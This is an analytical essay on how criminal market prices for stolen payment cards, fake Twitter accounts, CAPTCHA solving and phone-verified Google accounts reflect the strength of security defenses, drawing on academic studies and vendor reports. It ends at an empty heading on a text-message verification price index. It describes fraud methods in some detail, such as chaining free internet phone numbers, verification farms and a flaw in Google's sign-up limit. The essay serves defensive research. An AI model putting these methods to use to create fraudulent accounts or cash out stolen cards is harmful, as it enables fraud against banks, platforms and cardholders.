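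The price of chip cards depended on both the chip and how many stores had stopped swiping, because a copied stripe fails when a store refuses to swipe it. The chip made each stolen card less useful, but the shop's profit before running costs still rose from $5.6 million in 2016 to $9.1 million in 2018.

### Telling banks from merchants

The price of stolen cards falls both when banks block more fraud and when merchants lose more data, so it helps to know how many cards were sold as well. The number sold falls when banks block more fraud, because buyers want fewer cards at any given price, but rises when merchants lose more data.

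The median price of stripe data fell by 19% between 2015 and 2018. The shop's yearly revenue, nearly all from stripe data, rose from $13.4 million to $33.5 million, although the 2015 figure does not cover a full year. The shop was therefore selling many more cards at lower prices. It was new in 2015 and was no doubt winning customers from its rivals, but more customers alone would have raised prices. Supply must have grown faster than demand, which suggests that merchants were losing more data. Meanwhile, the lower price of chip cards shows that stolen cards were becoming harder to use. Both changes lowered the price, but no one could tell from the overall median alone how much each contributed.

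The median price of card details, by contrast, rose from $5.46 to $14.55. The true increase was larger, because 96% of them came with a right to a refund in 2015 and only 17% did in 2018. Suppliers kept adding more cards, so the price must have risen because demand grew, not because better security at online merchants left thieves with fewer cards to sell. Demand probably grew because chips had made fraud in stores harder. A Federal Reserve study that Aliapoulios and colleagues cite estimated that, after American banks adopted chips, fraud in person fell by 20.9% and fraud without the card present rose by 34.4%. If so, a defense in stores raised the price of card details used online, and a website owner who saw the higher price might have wrongly credited their own security.

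Card details remained scarce. Their suppliers kept 81% of the sale price on average, compared with 55% for stripe data, and one supplier brought in almost 60% of the revenue from card details. Good security at online merchants or a shortage of thieves with the right skills could explain part of this scarcity. Aliapoulios and colleagues did not know how the suppliers had stolen the cards or how much money the buyers made from them.

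A drop in demand later roughly halved the price of stripe data. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, stores closed and people stayed at home, so criminals had fewer places to use a counterfeit card. The security company Gemini Advisory told Fortune (2020) that the median price fell from about $12.50 in December to $6.30 in June.

### Should banks buy their cards back?

Bulakh and Gupta pointed out that buying cards back would work only if the shop deleted the data after the sale, and they did not recommend it. If the shop did delete the data, a bank that bought a card for $8 would avoid paying $10 to replace it.

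Even if a shop deletes a stolen card's data after a bank buys it, the thief who supplied the card still has a copy. *Carding-as-a-Service*, by the security company Rapid7, describes resellers who appear to offer identical data in several shops at once. The bank must still replace the card or risk finding the same number in another shop, and if it replaces the card, the $8 it paid for the data was an extra cost.

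A bank would also pay for many cards that criminals would never have bought. Customers of the leaked shop left 73% of its 3.21 million Chase cards unsold. Buying all the Chase cards at the $3 median price would have cost nearly $10 million. The cheapest cards seem to save a bank the most compared with issuing replacements, but they are often the ones that buyers expect to fail.

A bank that bought back its stolen cards would also be paying the thieves. At the average rates in the leaked records, the thief would get $5.50 of every $10 a bank spent on stripe data and $8.10 of every $10 it spent on card details. A bank that reliably bought all its stolen cards on sale would be a better customer than most criminals, so thieves would have a reason to steal more of its cards.

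The comparison also leaves out the cheaper option of keeping the card active and monitoring it. Bulakh and Gupta cite a bankers' association estimate that banks lose an average of $331 per stolen debit card. If that is the loss when a criminal uses the card, a $10 replacement saves money only when the chance of fraud is above about 3%. The chance may well be lower for a card that has sat unsold for months.

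Buying a few cards from a new batch makes more sense, because a bank can look for a store where all the cardholders used their cards and then protect everyone else who shopped there. A dozen cards at $15 would cost $180 and might expose a breach affecting thousands of customers. The test purchases in the leaked records suggest that banks already do something like this. A bank could also cancel each card before the shop checked it and claim a refund, although the shop stopped giving refunds to customers who got them on more than 40% of their purchases.

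### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all recent figures come from companies that sell protection against fraud or data theft, and nearly all are asking prices. In NordVPN's *Up for grabs*, NordStellar, a monitoring service from the same company, analyzed 50,705 card listings collected in May 2025. An American card cost $11.51, a Canadian one $5.88, most European ones about $8 and a Japanese one $22.80. The global average was around $8, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Global Stolen Payment Card Average $8* (2025).

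A later NordVPN study of more than 28,000 listings from January 2025 to February 2026 put the median price of a stolen British card at about £9, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Stolen payment cards become low-cost commodity*. *Stolen UK payment cards sell for $12 on the dark web* (Çıtak, 2026) gives this as about $12. The listings covered 16 kinds of stolen goods, so only some were for cards.

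Rapid7, which sells alerts to banks whose cards appear in these shops, gives price ranges for three of them on a page last updated in February 2026. Findsome charged $4 to $25 per card, UltimateShop $10 to $30, and Brian's Club, which sells stripe data as well as card details, $17 to $49. Customers on other criminal sites complain that Findsome and UltimateShop charge high prices for cards that are often dead, so a working card costs more than the list price by an unknown amount.

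Roundups of stolen-card prices need particular care because they can present old figures as current. Stingrai's *Dark Web Data Pricing 2026* (2026) advertises verified prices for 2025 and 2026, but its $120 price for a card with a $5,000 balance comes from a 2023 price index that has had no new edition since.

NordVPN reports that prices doubled in most countries between 2023 and 2025 and rose by as much as 444% in one. Mission Critical's *Six million stolen payment cards found on the dark web* describes an earlier NordVPN study that estimated the average price of an American card at $6.86. Compared with that estimate, the American price rose by about two-thirds, while the Canadian price fell by 26%. Each study covered the cards on sale when the researchers collected their data, so differences in the mix of shops, card types or extra personal data could explain some of these changes.

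Adrianus Warmenhoven, an adviser to NordVPN, says that prices rise "when usable cards are harder to come by". This can be consistent with the rule that faster blocking lowers prices, because the effect depends on when the bank acts. If a bank cancels a card before anyone buys it, a shop that gives refunds has one fewer working card to sell, and the remaining ones may become more expensive. If the bank cancels it an hour after the sale, the buyer loses his money and will offer less for the next card. The same improvement at a bank could therefore push the price either way, and listings do not show when banks cancel cards.

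Recorded Future, which sells fraud data to banks, counted 142 million stolen cards on sale in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024, in its *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report*. It attributes part of the drop to police action, including the closure of a shop called BidenCash. Criminals also gave away about as many card records for free, 26% more than the year before, so merchants may not have protected their data any better. Only 15% of the cards on sale were usable in physical stores. In the leaked shop, 97% had been stripe data, although that was a single shop.

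Buying the card has also become a smaller part of the attack. Many banks now text a one-time code to the cardholder before approving an online payment, and Recorded Future's analysts describe a growing trade in tools and services for intercepting these codes. A criminal who buys a card for $8 may have to spend more than that to get the code, and without it the card may be worthless to him. The codes make fraud more expensive, but the added expense appears in the price of the interception tools and services, while the card itself may become cheaper.

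## Bulk Twitter accounts, 2012–2013

Sellers of fake Twitter accounts, unlike sellers of stolen cards, have to create what they sell, so the price of the accounts should in principle follow the cost of getting past Twitter's sign-up checks. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, at a median price of 4 cents. Twitter permitted the purchases and let them see each account's sign-up and login records. Kurt Thomas, who also led the 2015 survey, was working at Twitter at the time.

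### Buying from criminals

The researchers looked for merchants through search engines, on forums for spammers and on the freelance sites Fiverr and Freelancer. Ten of the 27 had their own websites, five advertised on the forums and twelve on the freelance sites. The researchers placed a test order with each merchant and, if the accounts were genuine, decided whether to keep buying based on the quality of the accounts and how much Twitter spam the merchant seemed to be responsible for. They then ordered every two weeks where they could, usually 1,000 accounts at a time. Ten merchants received only one order, and the two busiest received 15 each.

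Merchants filled 140 of the 144 orders, 70% of them within a day, and some replaced bad accounts within 48 hours. Thomas and colleagues do not report what share of the accounts worked on delivery in normal times. Eight merchants tried to sell them a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Merchants also resold about 6% of the accounts, typically within five days. The researchers could see this because they had deliberately left the passwords unchanged, so a buyer who changed them would have had less trouble with resale.

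Because the researchers bought the accounts, they recorded sale prices rather than asking prices. Damon McCoy also worked on *Dirty Jobs*, an earlier study that shows why this matters. Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues posted 15 jobs on Freelancer to see what workers would charge for accounts, links and spam. Only 47 of the 228 bids were in line with market rates. Most of the others were minimum bids, and the worker gave the real price in a private message or offered to negotiate outside the site. These placeholder bids would have pulled the average price down, whereas unsold offers in the chat channels pushed the average asking price up.

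Buying also gives criminals money and, when a merchant registers accounts to order, directly causes more fake sign-ups. The team agreed on rules with Twitter beforehand. They never logged into or tweeted from the accounts, bought only from merchants who advertised publicly, and examined personal data only on Twitter's premises. They could not get permission from the other companies whose accounts were on sale, so their prices for Facebook, Google, Hotmail and Yahoo accounts are only asking prices. According to Krebs on Security (2013), they spent more than $5,000, between 1% and 4% of what they estimated the merchants earned in a year.

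The 2010 study of CAPTCHA-solving services raised a harder ethical question, because the researchers signed up as workers as well as customers. They wanted to know which websites the services' customers were attacking, but any CAPTCHA they solved would have helped an attacker. So Motoyama and colleagues submitted each CAPTCHA they received to the same service as paying customers, and another worker solved it. The attacker got the answer he would have got anyway, and the service earned slightly more.

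### The price of a CAPTCHA

Motoyama and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged by how much an attacker must pay to have it solved. That cost reduces his expected profit, and the CAPTCHA succeeds as a defense if his revenue can't cover it. For example, at $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a spammer pays a tenth of a cent for the one he needs to open a webmail account. Using an earlier estimate that pharmaceutical spam earned about $0.00001 per message, they calculated that he would break even after about 100 messages. They warned that the estimate came from a single study of spam sent by another method.

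A site can therefore rely on the CAPTCHA alone until an account is about to become profitable. It should then use a check that is more expensive and more annoying to honest users, such as a code sent to a phone. If the price of a solved CAPTCHA falls by half, the spammer breaks even after 50 messages, so the site has to act sooner.

The price of solving CAPTCHAs had fallen slightly by the time the Twitter study began. Antigate, one of the two cheapest services in 2010, got its answers from workers on a site called Kolotibablo. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) gives later figures for both.

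| Per 1,000 CAPTCHAs | Customer's price at Antigate | Worker's pay at Kolotibablo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2009–2010 | $1.00 | $0.50 to just over $0.75 |
| January 2012 | $0.70–1.00 | $0.35–1.00 |

Pay was similar at 2Captcha, where the security company F5 earned about 40 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs solved, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day, in an undated trial for *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*. Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for so little. Motoyama and colleagues would have agreed that CAPTCHAs do not prevent automated sign-ups, but they thought even a small cost would stop the least profitable abuse.

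CAPTCHAs added very little to the cost of creating Twitter accounts. The median price was $40 per thousand accounts, about 40 times the price of solving a thousand CAPTCHAs. Twitter asked for a CAPTCHA only when several sign-ups came from the same network address, so merchants had solved one for just 35% of the accounts the researchers bought. If every answer had been correct, CAPTCHAs would have cost merchants about 35 cents per thousand accounts, less than 1% of the price.

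Judging by other sign-ups from the same addresses, the merchants failed 92% of Twitter's CAPTCHAs. In the 2010 study, human solving services got 86–89% right, and software got 18–30% right even on a difficult CAPTCHA. Thomas and colleagues could not explain why the merchants did so badly.

Twitter's CAPTCHA blocked 92% of attempts but added little to the price of an account, because each attempt cost so little. Merchants needed an average of 12.5 attempts to get through. If a merchant paid a tenth of a cent for every attempt, right or wrong, the answers for an account that required a CAPTCHA would have cost 1.25 cents. Averaged over all accounts, including the 65% that did not require one, this comes to 0.44 cents, or 11% of the median price. Merchants who used their own software probably paid less.

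### E-mail and network addresses

Twitter also asked new users to click a link sent to their e-mail address. Merchants did this for 77% of the accounts, mostly with Hotmail addresses, which they could buy in bulk. On one forum, a thousand Hotmail or Yahoo accounts cost $6 and a thousand Twitter accounts cost $40. Creating the e-mail accounts had often required solving CAPTCHAs too. In the 2010 study, Microsoft's CAPTCHAs, presumably including Hotmail's, were the most common kind on both worker sites the researchers joined, at 26% of the total on one and 43% on the other.

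Accounts without a confirmed e-mail address cost the team an average of $30 per thousand, and accounts with one cost $47, or 56% more. (*Fake users reap real gains*, an RCMP magazine's account of the study, gives 20%.) The extra $17 is about three times the price of the e-mail accounts. The work of clicking on confirmation links may explain some of the rest, but five merchants did not readily confirm addresses, and their accounts may have been cheaper for other reasons. The 2015 survey's figure for e-mail confirmation, about four cents per account, is more than twice as high and is close to the price of a whole account in this study.

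Merchants could also recover part of what they spent on e-mail addresses. Only 47% of the Twitter accounts came with the password to the e-mail address, and merchants sometimes resold the used addresses at a 20% discount. A merchant who bought a thousand addresses for $6 and resold them all for $4.80 would have spent a net $1.20. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggested that Twitter ask suspicious users to confirm their e-mail address again. Buyers without the e-mail password would fail, and merchants who supplied it could no longer sell the address to someone else.

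Finally, merchants needed many network addresses, because Twitter limited sign-ups from any single one. They registered 79% of the accounts from unique addresses, spread over 164 countries, and Thomas and colleagues believed that most of these belonged to hacked computers. To estimate how many addresses a merchant had, they borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They split the accounts a merchant had registered within 24 hours into an earlier and a later half and counted the addresses that appeared in both. If the halves used *m* and *c* addresses and *r* appeared in both, then:

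estimated number of addresses = (*m* + 1)(*c* + 1) / (*r* + 1) − 1

With 500 addresses in each half and 11 in common, for example, the estimated total is about 20,900. The largest merchant, accs.biz, had about 21,800 addresses, give or take 4,800. The RCMP article lists hacked computers in countries such as India and Ukraine at $6–10 per thousand.

These figures allow a rough budget for 1,000 confirmed accounts.

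| Barrier | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHAs | $0.25 | $4.40 |
| E-mail addresses | $0.80 | $6.00 |
| Network addresses | $0.60 | $10.00 |
| Total | $1.65 | $20.40 |

The low estimate assumes that every CAPTCHA answer is right, that the merchant resells all the e-mail addresses, and that each hacked computer registers ten accounts. The high estimate assumes that 92% of answers are wrong, that the merchant resells no addresses, and that each computer registers one account.

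Even the high total is only about half the median price of $40. The rest must have covered software, labor, payment fees, resellers and profit. Some merchants charged as little as $10, which suggests the low estimate is closer to their actual costs. With a margin this wide, merchants could have absorbed a moderate increase in the cost of any one barrier without raising their prices.

Prices were roughly stable over the ten months. Individual merchants seldom raised them, and never by more than 3 cents, although that is a large increase on a 4-cent account. Thomas and colleagues attributed the stability to the lack of pressure from Twitter.

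### Finding the merchants' other accounts

The purchases also showed how each merchant's software worked. One merchant's accounts had names such as Wendy Hunt and Kristina Levy, with the screen names WendyHunt5 and KristinaLevy6. (The researchers altered these examples slightly.) The researchers' program described each name as a sequence of uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits, recorded which parts reappeared in the screen name or e-mail address, and grouped accounts that followed the same pattern. It ignored groups of fewer than ten accounts.

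Many real people have screen names like WendyHunt5, so an account also had to match the way the merchant's software filled in the sign-up form. One Fiverr merchant completed the form within a second. Automated sign-ups also skipped things that new users often do, such as importing their contacts. Some merchants invented a different browser description for every account, but the descriptions often began the same way.

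In hand-checked samples, 99.99% of the accounts the program matched were fraudulent. It also recognized 95% of the accounts the team had bought. The researchers ran it on every account registered in the past year and found several million matches. In most months, the 27 merchants had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spamming, and at the peak they had registered 60%. Their prices therefore provide little information about the cost to spammers who got accounts some other way, and those spammers usually held at least 80% of the suspended accounts.

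To estimate revenue, Thomas and colleagues counted an account as sold if it had ever tweeted or formed a connection with another user. They multiplied the number sold by each merchant's lowest and highest prices and got $127,000 to $459,000 for the year. They report that 73% of the accounts were sold and 37% were still unsold, which adds up to 110%, so at least one figure is wrong. Either way, the merchants earned very little compared with the tens of millions of dollars that other studies attributed to spam and fake antivirus software. The most successful spammers could probably have paid several times as much for accounts.

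### The mass suspension

Twitter checked the program's results and suspended the accounts the program had identified, first in batches of ten thousand, then a hundred thousand, then the rest. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter found that 93% of those appeals were fraudulent. Thomas and colleagues estimated that Twitter had disabled 95% of all the fake accounts the 27 merchants had registered, including many that spammers had already bought. They based this estimate on the share of the team's purchased accounts that the program recognized, assuming that those accounts were typical of what the merchants had registered.

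The researchers immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received. When they asked for replacements, one merchant answered that all his stock was gone and that the same had happened to every seller. Another, buyaccs.com, posted a notice in Russian that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. The team saw no appreciable increase in prices or delivery delays.

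Two weeks later, Thomas and colleagues bought 6,879 more accounts, and this time 54% were already suspended. Merchants had begun to register new accounts, and Krebs on Security reported that the larger merchants were selling again within a few weeks. The researchers did not report prices after that, or how much spam the suspension prevented.

### Price or survival time

The suspension did not show up in the price lists, but the share of accounts that still worked on delivery fell to 10% just after it and recovered to 46% two weeks later. At the median price of 4 cents, with no refunds or replacements, a working account would have cost 40 cents and then almost 9 cents, compared with presumably little more than 4 cents before the suspension.

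The suspension destroyed the merchants' stock but did not make new accounts harder to register. Once they had replaced their stock, merchants could sell at the old price and make the same profit. A shortage might have raised prices in the meantime, but merchants kept filling orders with suspended accounts, which buyers could not detect until they tried to log in. Some merchants may not have known the accounts were suspended. Buyaccs.com stopped selling, so it had no price to record.

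Sellers' prices were also a poor guide to how long their accounts lasted. The most expensive merchant in the study, on Fiverr, charged 20 cents an account and resold 97% of the accounts it had already sold to the team. Twitter eventually suspended 57% of the accounts from Fiverr sellers but only 5% of those from merchants with their own websites, most of whom charged 10 cents or less.

Survival time is also a limited measure here. The researchers never used the accounts, and Twitter mostly looked for abusive behavior, so it suspended only 8% of them before the mass suspension. A spammer's account would presumably have lasted much less time once it began sending links. Calculating the cost per unit of abuse would require knowing how many messages such an account sent before Twitter caught it. Thomas and colleagues had access to records that could have shown this for the accounts their program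 identified, but they did not publish a figure.

The program could have affected the price if Twitter had used it during sign-up, which the researchers were helping Twitter to do. If it had blocked 95% of the merchants' attempts, each account would have cost 20 times as much to register. In the rough budget above, that raises the cost of a thousand accounts from $1.65–$20.40 to $33–$408. At the upper end, merchants could not have kept selling at $40.

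The merchants would probably have changed their software instead. Several seem to have done so in October and January, before they had any reason to suspect the study, and the researchers' program missed many of their later accounts until it was trained on new purchases. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that keeping up with the merchants meant continuing to buy from them, which was a lot of work. Twitter would also have learned from regular purchases how many of the accounts on sale still worked.

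## Phone-verified and aged Google accounts, 2013–2014

Unlike Twitter's mass suspension, Google's phone check made new accounts harder to register. Anyone who wanted accounts in bulk needed phone numbers that could receive Google's sign-up codes, and those numbers cost money. The price of a Google account fell when merchants found a supply of free numbers, and recovered after Google stopped accepting most of them. Among the markets where researchers have recorded prices, this is the clearest case of a price falling when a defense weakened and rising when it was strengthened.

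*Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) covers the trade from July 2013 to April 2014. Kurt Thomas had moved from Twitter to Google, where three of his five coauthors also worked. The team tracked the prices advertised by 14 merchants and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them, then another 2,478 in April 2014. As with Twitter, the team used the purchased accounts to learn how the merchants had registered them. Google supplied a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that it had disabled for abuse, with the carrier and country of each phone number.

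The accounts cost $85–500 per thousand. Merchants delivered within 24 to 48 hours, and every account in the first purchase worked, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. Before its mass suspension, Twitter had suspended only 8% of the Twitter accounts the researchers bought.

### What a phone number cost

The slides for the conference talk *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* list what merchants paid to get past a website's checks other than phone verification. Solving a thousand CAPTCHAs cost 70 cents. A thousand e-mail accounts cost $5 at Mail.ru and $8 at Yahoo, and a merchant could rent 15,000 to 30,000 network addresses for $250 a month. Google asked for a CAPTCHA in 56% of the sign-ups. Even with a new e-mail account and a new network address for every Google account, getting past these checks would have added only about $25 per thousand Google accounts.

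Merchants solved 96% of Google's CAPTCHAs, which suggests that they hired people to do it, whereas merchants selling Twitter accounts had failed 92% of theirs. The Google merchants registered fewer than 20 accounts from any one network address.

A phone number is harder to come by, because a program cannot receive a text message without one. SIM cards cost merchants $140–420 per thousand, or 14 to 42 cents each. They could also buy single codes on a site where people with phones listed their numbers and passed on whatever code arrived, for about 20 cents per message. The expense per account depends on how often a merchant can use the same number:

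phone cost per account = price of a number / accounts registered with it

Merchants reused most phone numbers, and with one method they registered five accounts per number. The table below applies the formula to the prices in the slides.

| Source of the phone number | Phone cost per 1,000 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| SIM cards, one account each | $140–420 |
| Codes bought singly | about $200 |
| SIM cards, five accounts each | $28–84 |
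| Free internet numbers, 25 accounts per CAPTCHA | about 3 cents |

Nobody will keep selling accounts for less than the phone numbers cost, so the cheapest source of numbers sets a floor under the price. The floor moves when merchants find a cheaper source or Google limits how often they can use a number. Some merchants sold accounts for $85 per thousand, less than half the price of a thousand verification codes, so they must have had another source of numbers.

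### Numbers for the price of a CAPTCHA

That source was internet telephone services, which give users phone numbers that work in an app, without a SIM card. Some gave out numbers for free. A merchant solved a CAPTCHA at a free texting service to get a number. He used it to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's own telephone service, and registered five Google accounts with each of those five. One CAPTCHA produced 25 phone-verified accounts, so a thousand accounts took 40 CAPTCHAs.

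Between October and January, this method produced 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. Accounts verified with Internet numbers made up 24% of the whole sample, so merchants must have used the method mainly in those months.

The sample also contained many ordinary mobile numbers from India (22% of the accounts) and Indonesia (12%). Merchants had access to a number for less than an hour, while honest users had access for about a month. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the numbers came from human verification farms, where workers receive codes for strangers, because the numbers came from the same places as the workers who solve CAPTCHAs. Cheap labor and SIM cards in one country had weakened a check that was expensive to pass in another.

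### The fall and the recovery

Prices fell by 30–40% while merchants were using these methods. If that fall brought the price to $85 per thousand accounts, the earlier price was roughly $120–140 and the drop was about $36–57. A merchant who had been using each SIM card for five accounts would have saved $28–84 per thousand by no longer buying the cards, which is enough to explain a drop of that size. The match is only rough because the starting price is inferred.

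For merchants with free phone numbers, the cost of passing the phone check fell from tens of dollars per thousand accounts to a few cents, yet accounts became only about a third cheaper. Sellers still had to pay for labor, software and network addresses, and they presumably kept some of the savings. Someone who judged the phone check by the price of accounts would have concluded that it had weakened, when it had nearly stopped working against these merchants.

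Google responded in January by blocking the internet numbers that anyone could get by solving a CAPTCHA and limiting every other internet number it knew of to verifying one account. It applied the same limit to numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices then returned to their level before merchants began using internet numbers.

Google could not refuse every carrier that merchants used without turning away many honest users. Merchants had used more than 1,000 carriers, although ten of them supplied half of the abusive accounts. Honest users made 41% of registrations at Bandwidth.com, the American carrier behind the largest share of the disabled accounts, and 91–99% at the next seven carriers. Refusing the Indian carrier Bharti, where 98% of registrations were honest, would have turned away 49 honest users for every abusive account. Limiting each number to one account inconveniences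 far fewer people, mainly those who share a phone.

The new limit raised the phone cost per account fivefold for numbers that merchants had used five times. At one account per SIM card, the cards for a thousand accounts would have cost at least $140, about what a thousand cheap accounts had sold for before prices fell. Prices did not rise above their old level, so merchants probably found carriers that Google had not limited.

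The April purchase confirmed that they had changed their methods. Only 12% of the 2,478 accounts had a Bandwidth.com number, compared with 80% before. The 80% may not apply to the whole market, since Bandwidth.com accounted for only 19.9% of the 300,000 disabled accounts. The earlier purchases may have been made when Bandwidth.com numbers were most popular, or from merchants who relied on them more than others did. But even if the true earlier share was well below 80%, the drop to 12% was large.

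### What else could have moved the price

In their abstract, Thomas and colleagues say only that the free numbers and the suspected farms correlate with the lower prices. The evidence that they caused the lower prices is one fall and one recovery in the price of one company's accounts.

Competition among merchants could explain the fall in prices, because new sellers tend to undercut old ones. But it doesn't explain why prices rose again after Google's penalties, unless several sellers happened to quit at that time. Weaker demand is also possible, but it would have had to fall in the autumn, when spammers have holiday shoppers to reach, and recover in January, after the holidays.

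Changes in quality are harder to rule out. Google may have disabled accounts with internet phone numbers sooner than others, and buyers pay less for an account that won't last. Thomas and colleagues found that a merchant's price reflected quality, which they judged by how much of the accounts' value Google destroyed by disabling them. In an invented example, accounts at $130 per thousand have a 50% chance of lasting a month, and their replacements cost $85 per thousand and have a 33% chance. The price falls by a third, but a thousand accounts that last cost about $260 in both cases. The phone check has failed, but Google's later checks have made up for it. The researchers could have tested this by comparing how long accounts lasted by type of phone number.

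Prices for a second product from the same merchants would also have helped, as the prices of chipless cards did in the leaked shop, but the slides show only Google accounts. Phone-verified Facebook accounts, for example, need the same SIM cards and the same kind of labor. If their price had held steady while the price of Google accounts fell, cheaper SIM cards or desperate sellers could not have caused the drop.

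The abstract describes the fall as "market-wide", but according to the slides, prices above $150 per thousand remained stable. The fall was therefore limited to the cheaper accounts and may have involved fewer than 14 merchants, though the slides do not give the number. Some sellers may also have been reselling accounts from the same supplier, which would leave even fewer independent prices to support the result. The cheaper accounts are still the ones a defender should look at, because a spammer who can get working accounts for $85 has no reason to pay $500.

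Google introduced its January measures together, so the recovery does not show which of them mattered. Blocking the free numbers was probably the most important, since they were by far the cheapest source.

Google's claim in the 2015 blog post that it had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive may refer partly to this recovery. If so, much of the increase only restored the earlier price, and measuring from the low point after Google's own defense had failed overstates the company's progress. A price that falls by 30–40% must rise by 43–67% to return to its earlier level.

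### Price as an early warning

Thomas and colleagues recommended that companies "use pricing as an early warning of failing defenses". A price gives early warning only if it moves before the company learns about the problem in some other way. In their talk, they present the price drop first and the phone records afterwards, but they give no date for when Google first noticed the internet numbers, so it is unknown whether the price dropped before Google noticed. Merchants were using the free numbers heavily by October, and Google acted in January.

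The price is likely to lag, because a merchant who discovers free numbers saves money immediately but has no reason to charge less until a competitor discovers them too. Google knows the carrier of every number it sends a code to, so a sudden increase in sign-ups from Bandwidth.com would have appeared in its records the same day.

But someone has to look for it, and Google had records for more than 1,000 abused carriers. A merchant could also have found a way around the check that didn't involve carriers. The price would fall in either case, as long as sellers competed. The best argument for watching the price is that a company can see that registration has become cheaper before it knows how. The price would be even more useful to a smaller website that keeps poor records, or to an outsider who can't see them.

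A price drop cannot show what went wrong, though, and it can be a false alarm, as the fall in CAPTCHA prices would have been. One drop that coincided with a real failure is not enough to estimate how often a 30% drop would be a false alarm.

Regular purchases would have given Google more information. Merchants were already adapting in April, even though the price had recovered by then. The April accounts included numbers from internet telephone services that the team had not seen before, and merchants were using numbers as many times as Google allowed. At $85–500 per thousand, the whole purchase would have cost about $210 to $1,240, which is very little for Google.

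### Google's phone check in 2019

Google's phone check remained useful, but merchants kept selling verified accounts. Xie, Wang and colleagues found in *Exploring the Insecurity of Google Account Registration Protocol via Model Checking* that by 2019 Google rejected numbers from its own Google Voice and from Nexmo, another internet telephone provider. An ordinary mobile number could verify two accounts a day and ten in total. Phone-verified accounts were on sale for up to $4.50 each, or $4,500 per thousand, nine times the highest price in the 2014 study. The two prices come from different sellers, and $4.50 is the top of the range, so the increase in a typical price is unknown.

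Accounts with American numbers cost eight times as much as those with foreign ones. Free internet phone numbers had been an important source of American numbers in 2013, but Google had since closed it. A merchant who verified ten accounts with one number on a $30 monthly plan from AT&T or Verizon would pay $3 per account. But other plans charged only a few cents per message, and Google still accepted some numbers from public websites that display incoming texts for free. The price gap may also reflect demand, if American accounts were more useful to spammers.

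Xie and colleagues also found a way to avoid the phone check. Google let each device register three accounts a day without a phone number. To disguise a device, the researchers had to change its network, operating system and hardware together, including the motherboard. But Google checked the limit only once, partway through the sign-up, so someone could start many sign-ups, bring each of them past that point while the count was still low, and then finish them all. The researchers reported the flaws to Google.

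They estimated that an attacker who exploited such flaws could create accounts, including phone-verified ones, for as little as half of what the shops charged. The asking price is therefore what an attacker pays if he knows nothing about Google's registration system, and someone who studies it can pay less.

Penalizing carriers also relies on merchants using unusual ones. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* describes services that supply verification numbers from infected Android phones. Such a number would belong to an ordinary customer of an ordinary carrier, so the carrier's reputation would not mark it as suspicious.

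### Paying for age

Some buyers pay extra for an aged account, which the seller has left unused or lightly used for months so that it looks trustworthy. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of account shops, includes one that sells X (formerly Twitter) accounts.

| X accounts | New | Old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | $9 | $20 |
| Five | $40 | $95 |

The old account costs $11 more in both cases. DomainTools says this is because old accounts avoid the checks that sites apply to new ones and have built up signs of trust. The figures are one shop's asking prices for very small orders, so they can't be compared with the 4 cents that Twitter accounts cost in bulk in 2012.

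A seller can sell a new X account today for $9 or keep it to sell later for $20. Keeping it loses him money unless it has at least a 45% chance of surviving, or 42% at the bulk prices. If X suspended so many idle accounts that fewer survived, old ones would have to cost more. Google disabled 68% of the accounts in the 2014 study's first purchase within a month. A seller who lost unsold accounts at that rate would have to charge more than three times as much for a month-old account as for a new one.

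For a spammer to justify paying $20 for an old account instead of $9 for a new one, the old account must deliver at least 2.2 times as many messages before X shuts it off. If sites treated old and new accounts alike, the old ones would sell for no more, apart from the value of any followers they had. The higher price therefore suggests that X treats age as evidence of honesty, or at least that buyers believe it does. Sellers can easily fake that evidence by letting accounts age.

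Better defenses could raise or lower the premium for old accounts. Stricter limits on new accounts would raise it by making old ones relatively more valuable. Suspending more idle accounts would also raise it, since fewer would last long enough to be sold as old. DomainTools recommends flagging accounts that sit idle for a long time and then suddenly send many messages or create many ads. If X did this well, the premium would shrink, because an old account would no longer get more messages through than a new one.

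Some old accounts are stolen rather than farmed. DomainTools considers it nearly certain that Reddit accounts with high karma are stolen, because earning that much karma, the points other users award for posts and comments, takes years of real participation. The price of a stolen account behaves more like the price of a stolen card and has little to do with the cost of registering or storing accounts. A single price for "aged accounts" can cover both stolen and farmed accounts.

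The survey gives no usable premium for Gmail. A Chinese-language shop offers three-month-old accounts for ¥6.6, less than its advertised minimum of ¥9.9 (about $1.37).

In the 2014 data, merchants lost access to most phone numbers within an hour, so a merchant who stored accounts for three months could rarely have answered a second text message to the same number. Google or another site could therefore ask for a new code when an idle account becomes active, much as Thomas and colleagues had suggested that Twitter ask suspicious users to confirm their e-mail address again. This check would also lock out honest people who had changed their number.

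## A daily price index for text-message verification

In 2014, Google's researchers had to find merchants one at a time to learn what a phone-verified account cost. Websites now openly sell the text-message codes needed to sign up, and they list prices that a program can collect. A group at the University of Cambridge has recorded these prices every day since July 2024. Its Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) initially covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions, according to its *Methodology*. The platforms include social networks, online banks, crypto exchanges and AI services such as OpenAI's. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues analyzed the first year of data in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, which *Science* published in December 2025.

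### Renting a number for one text

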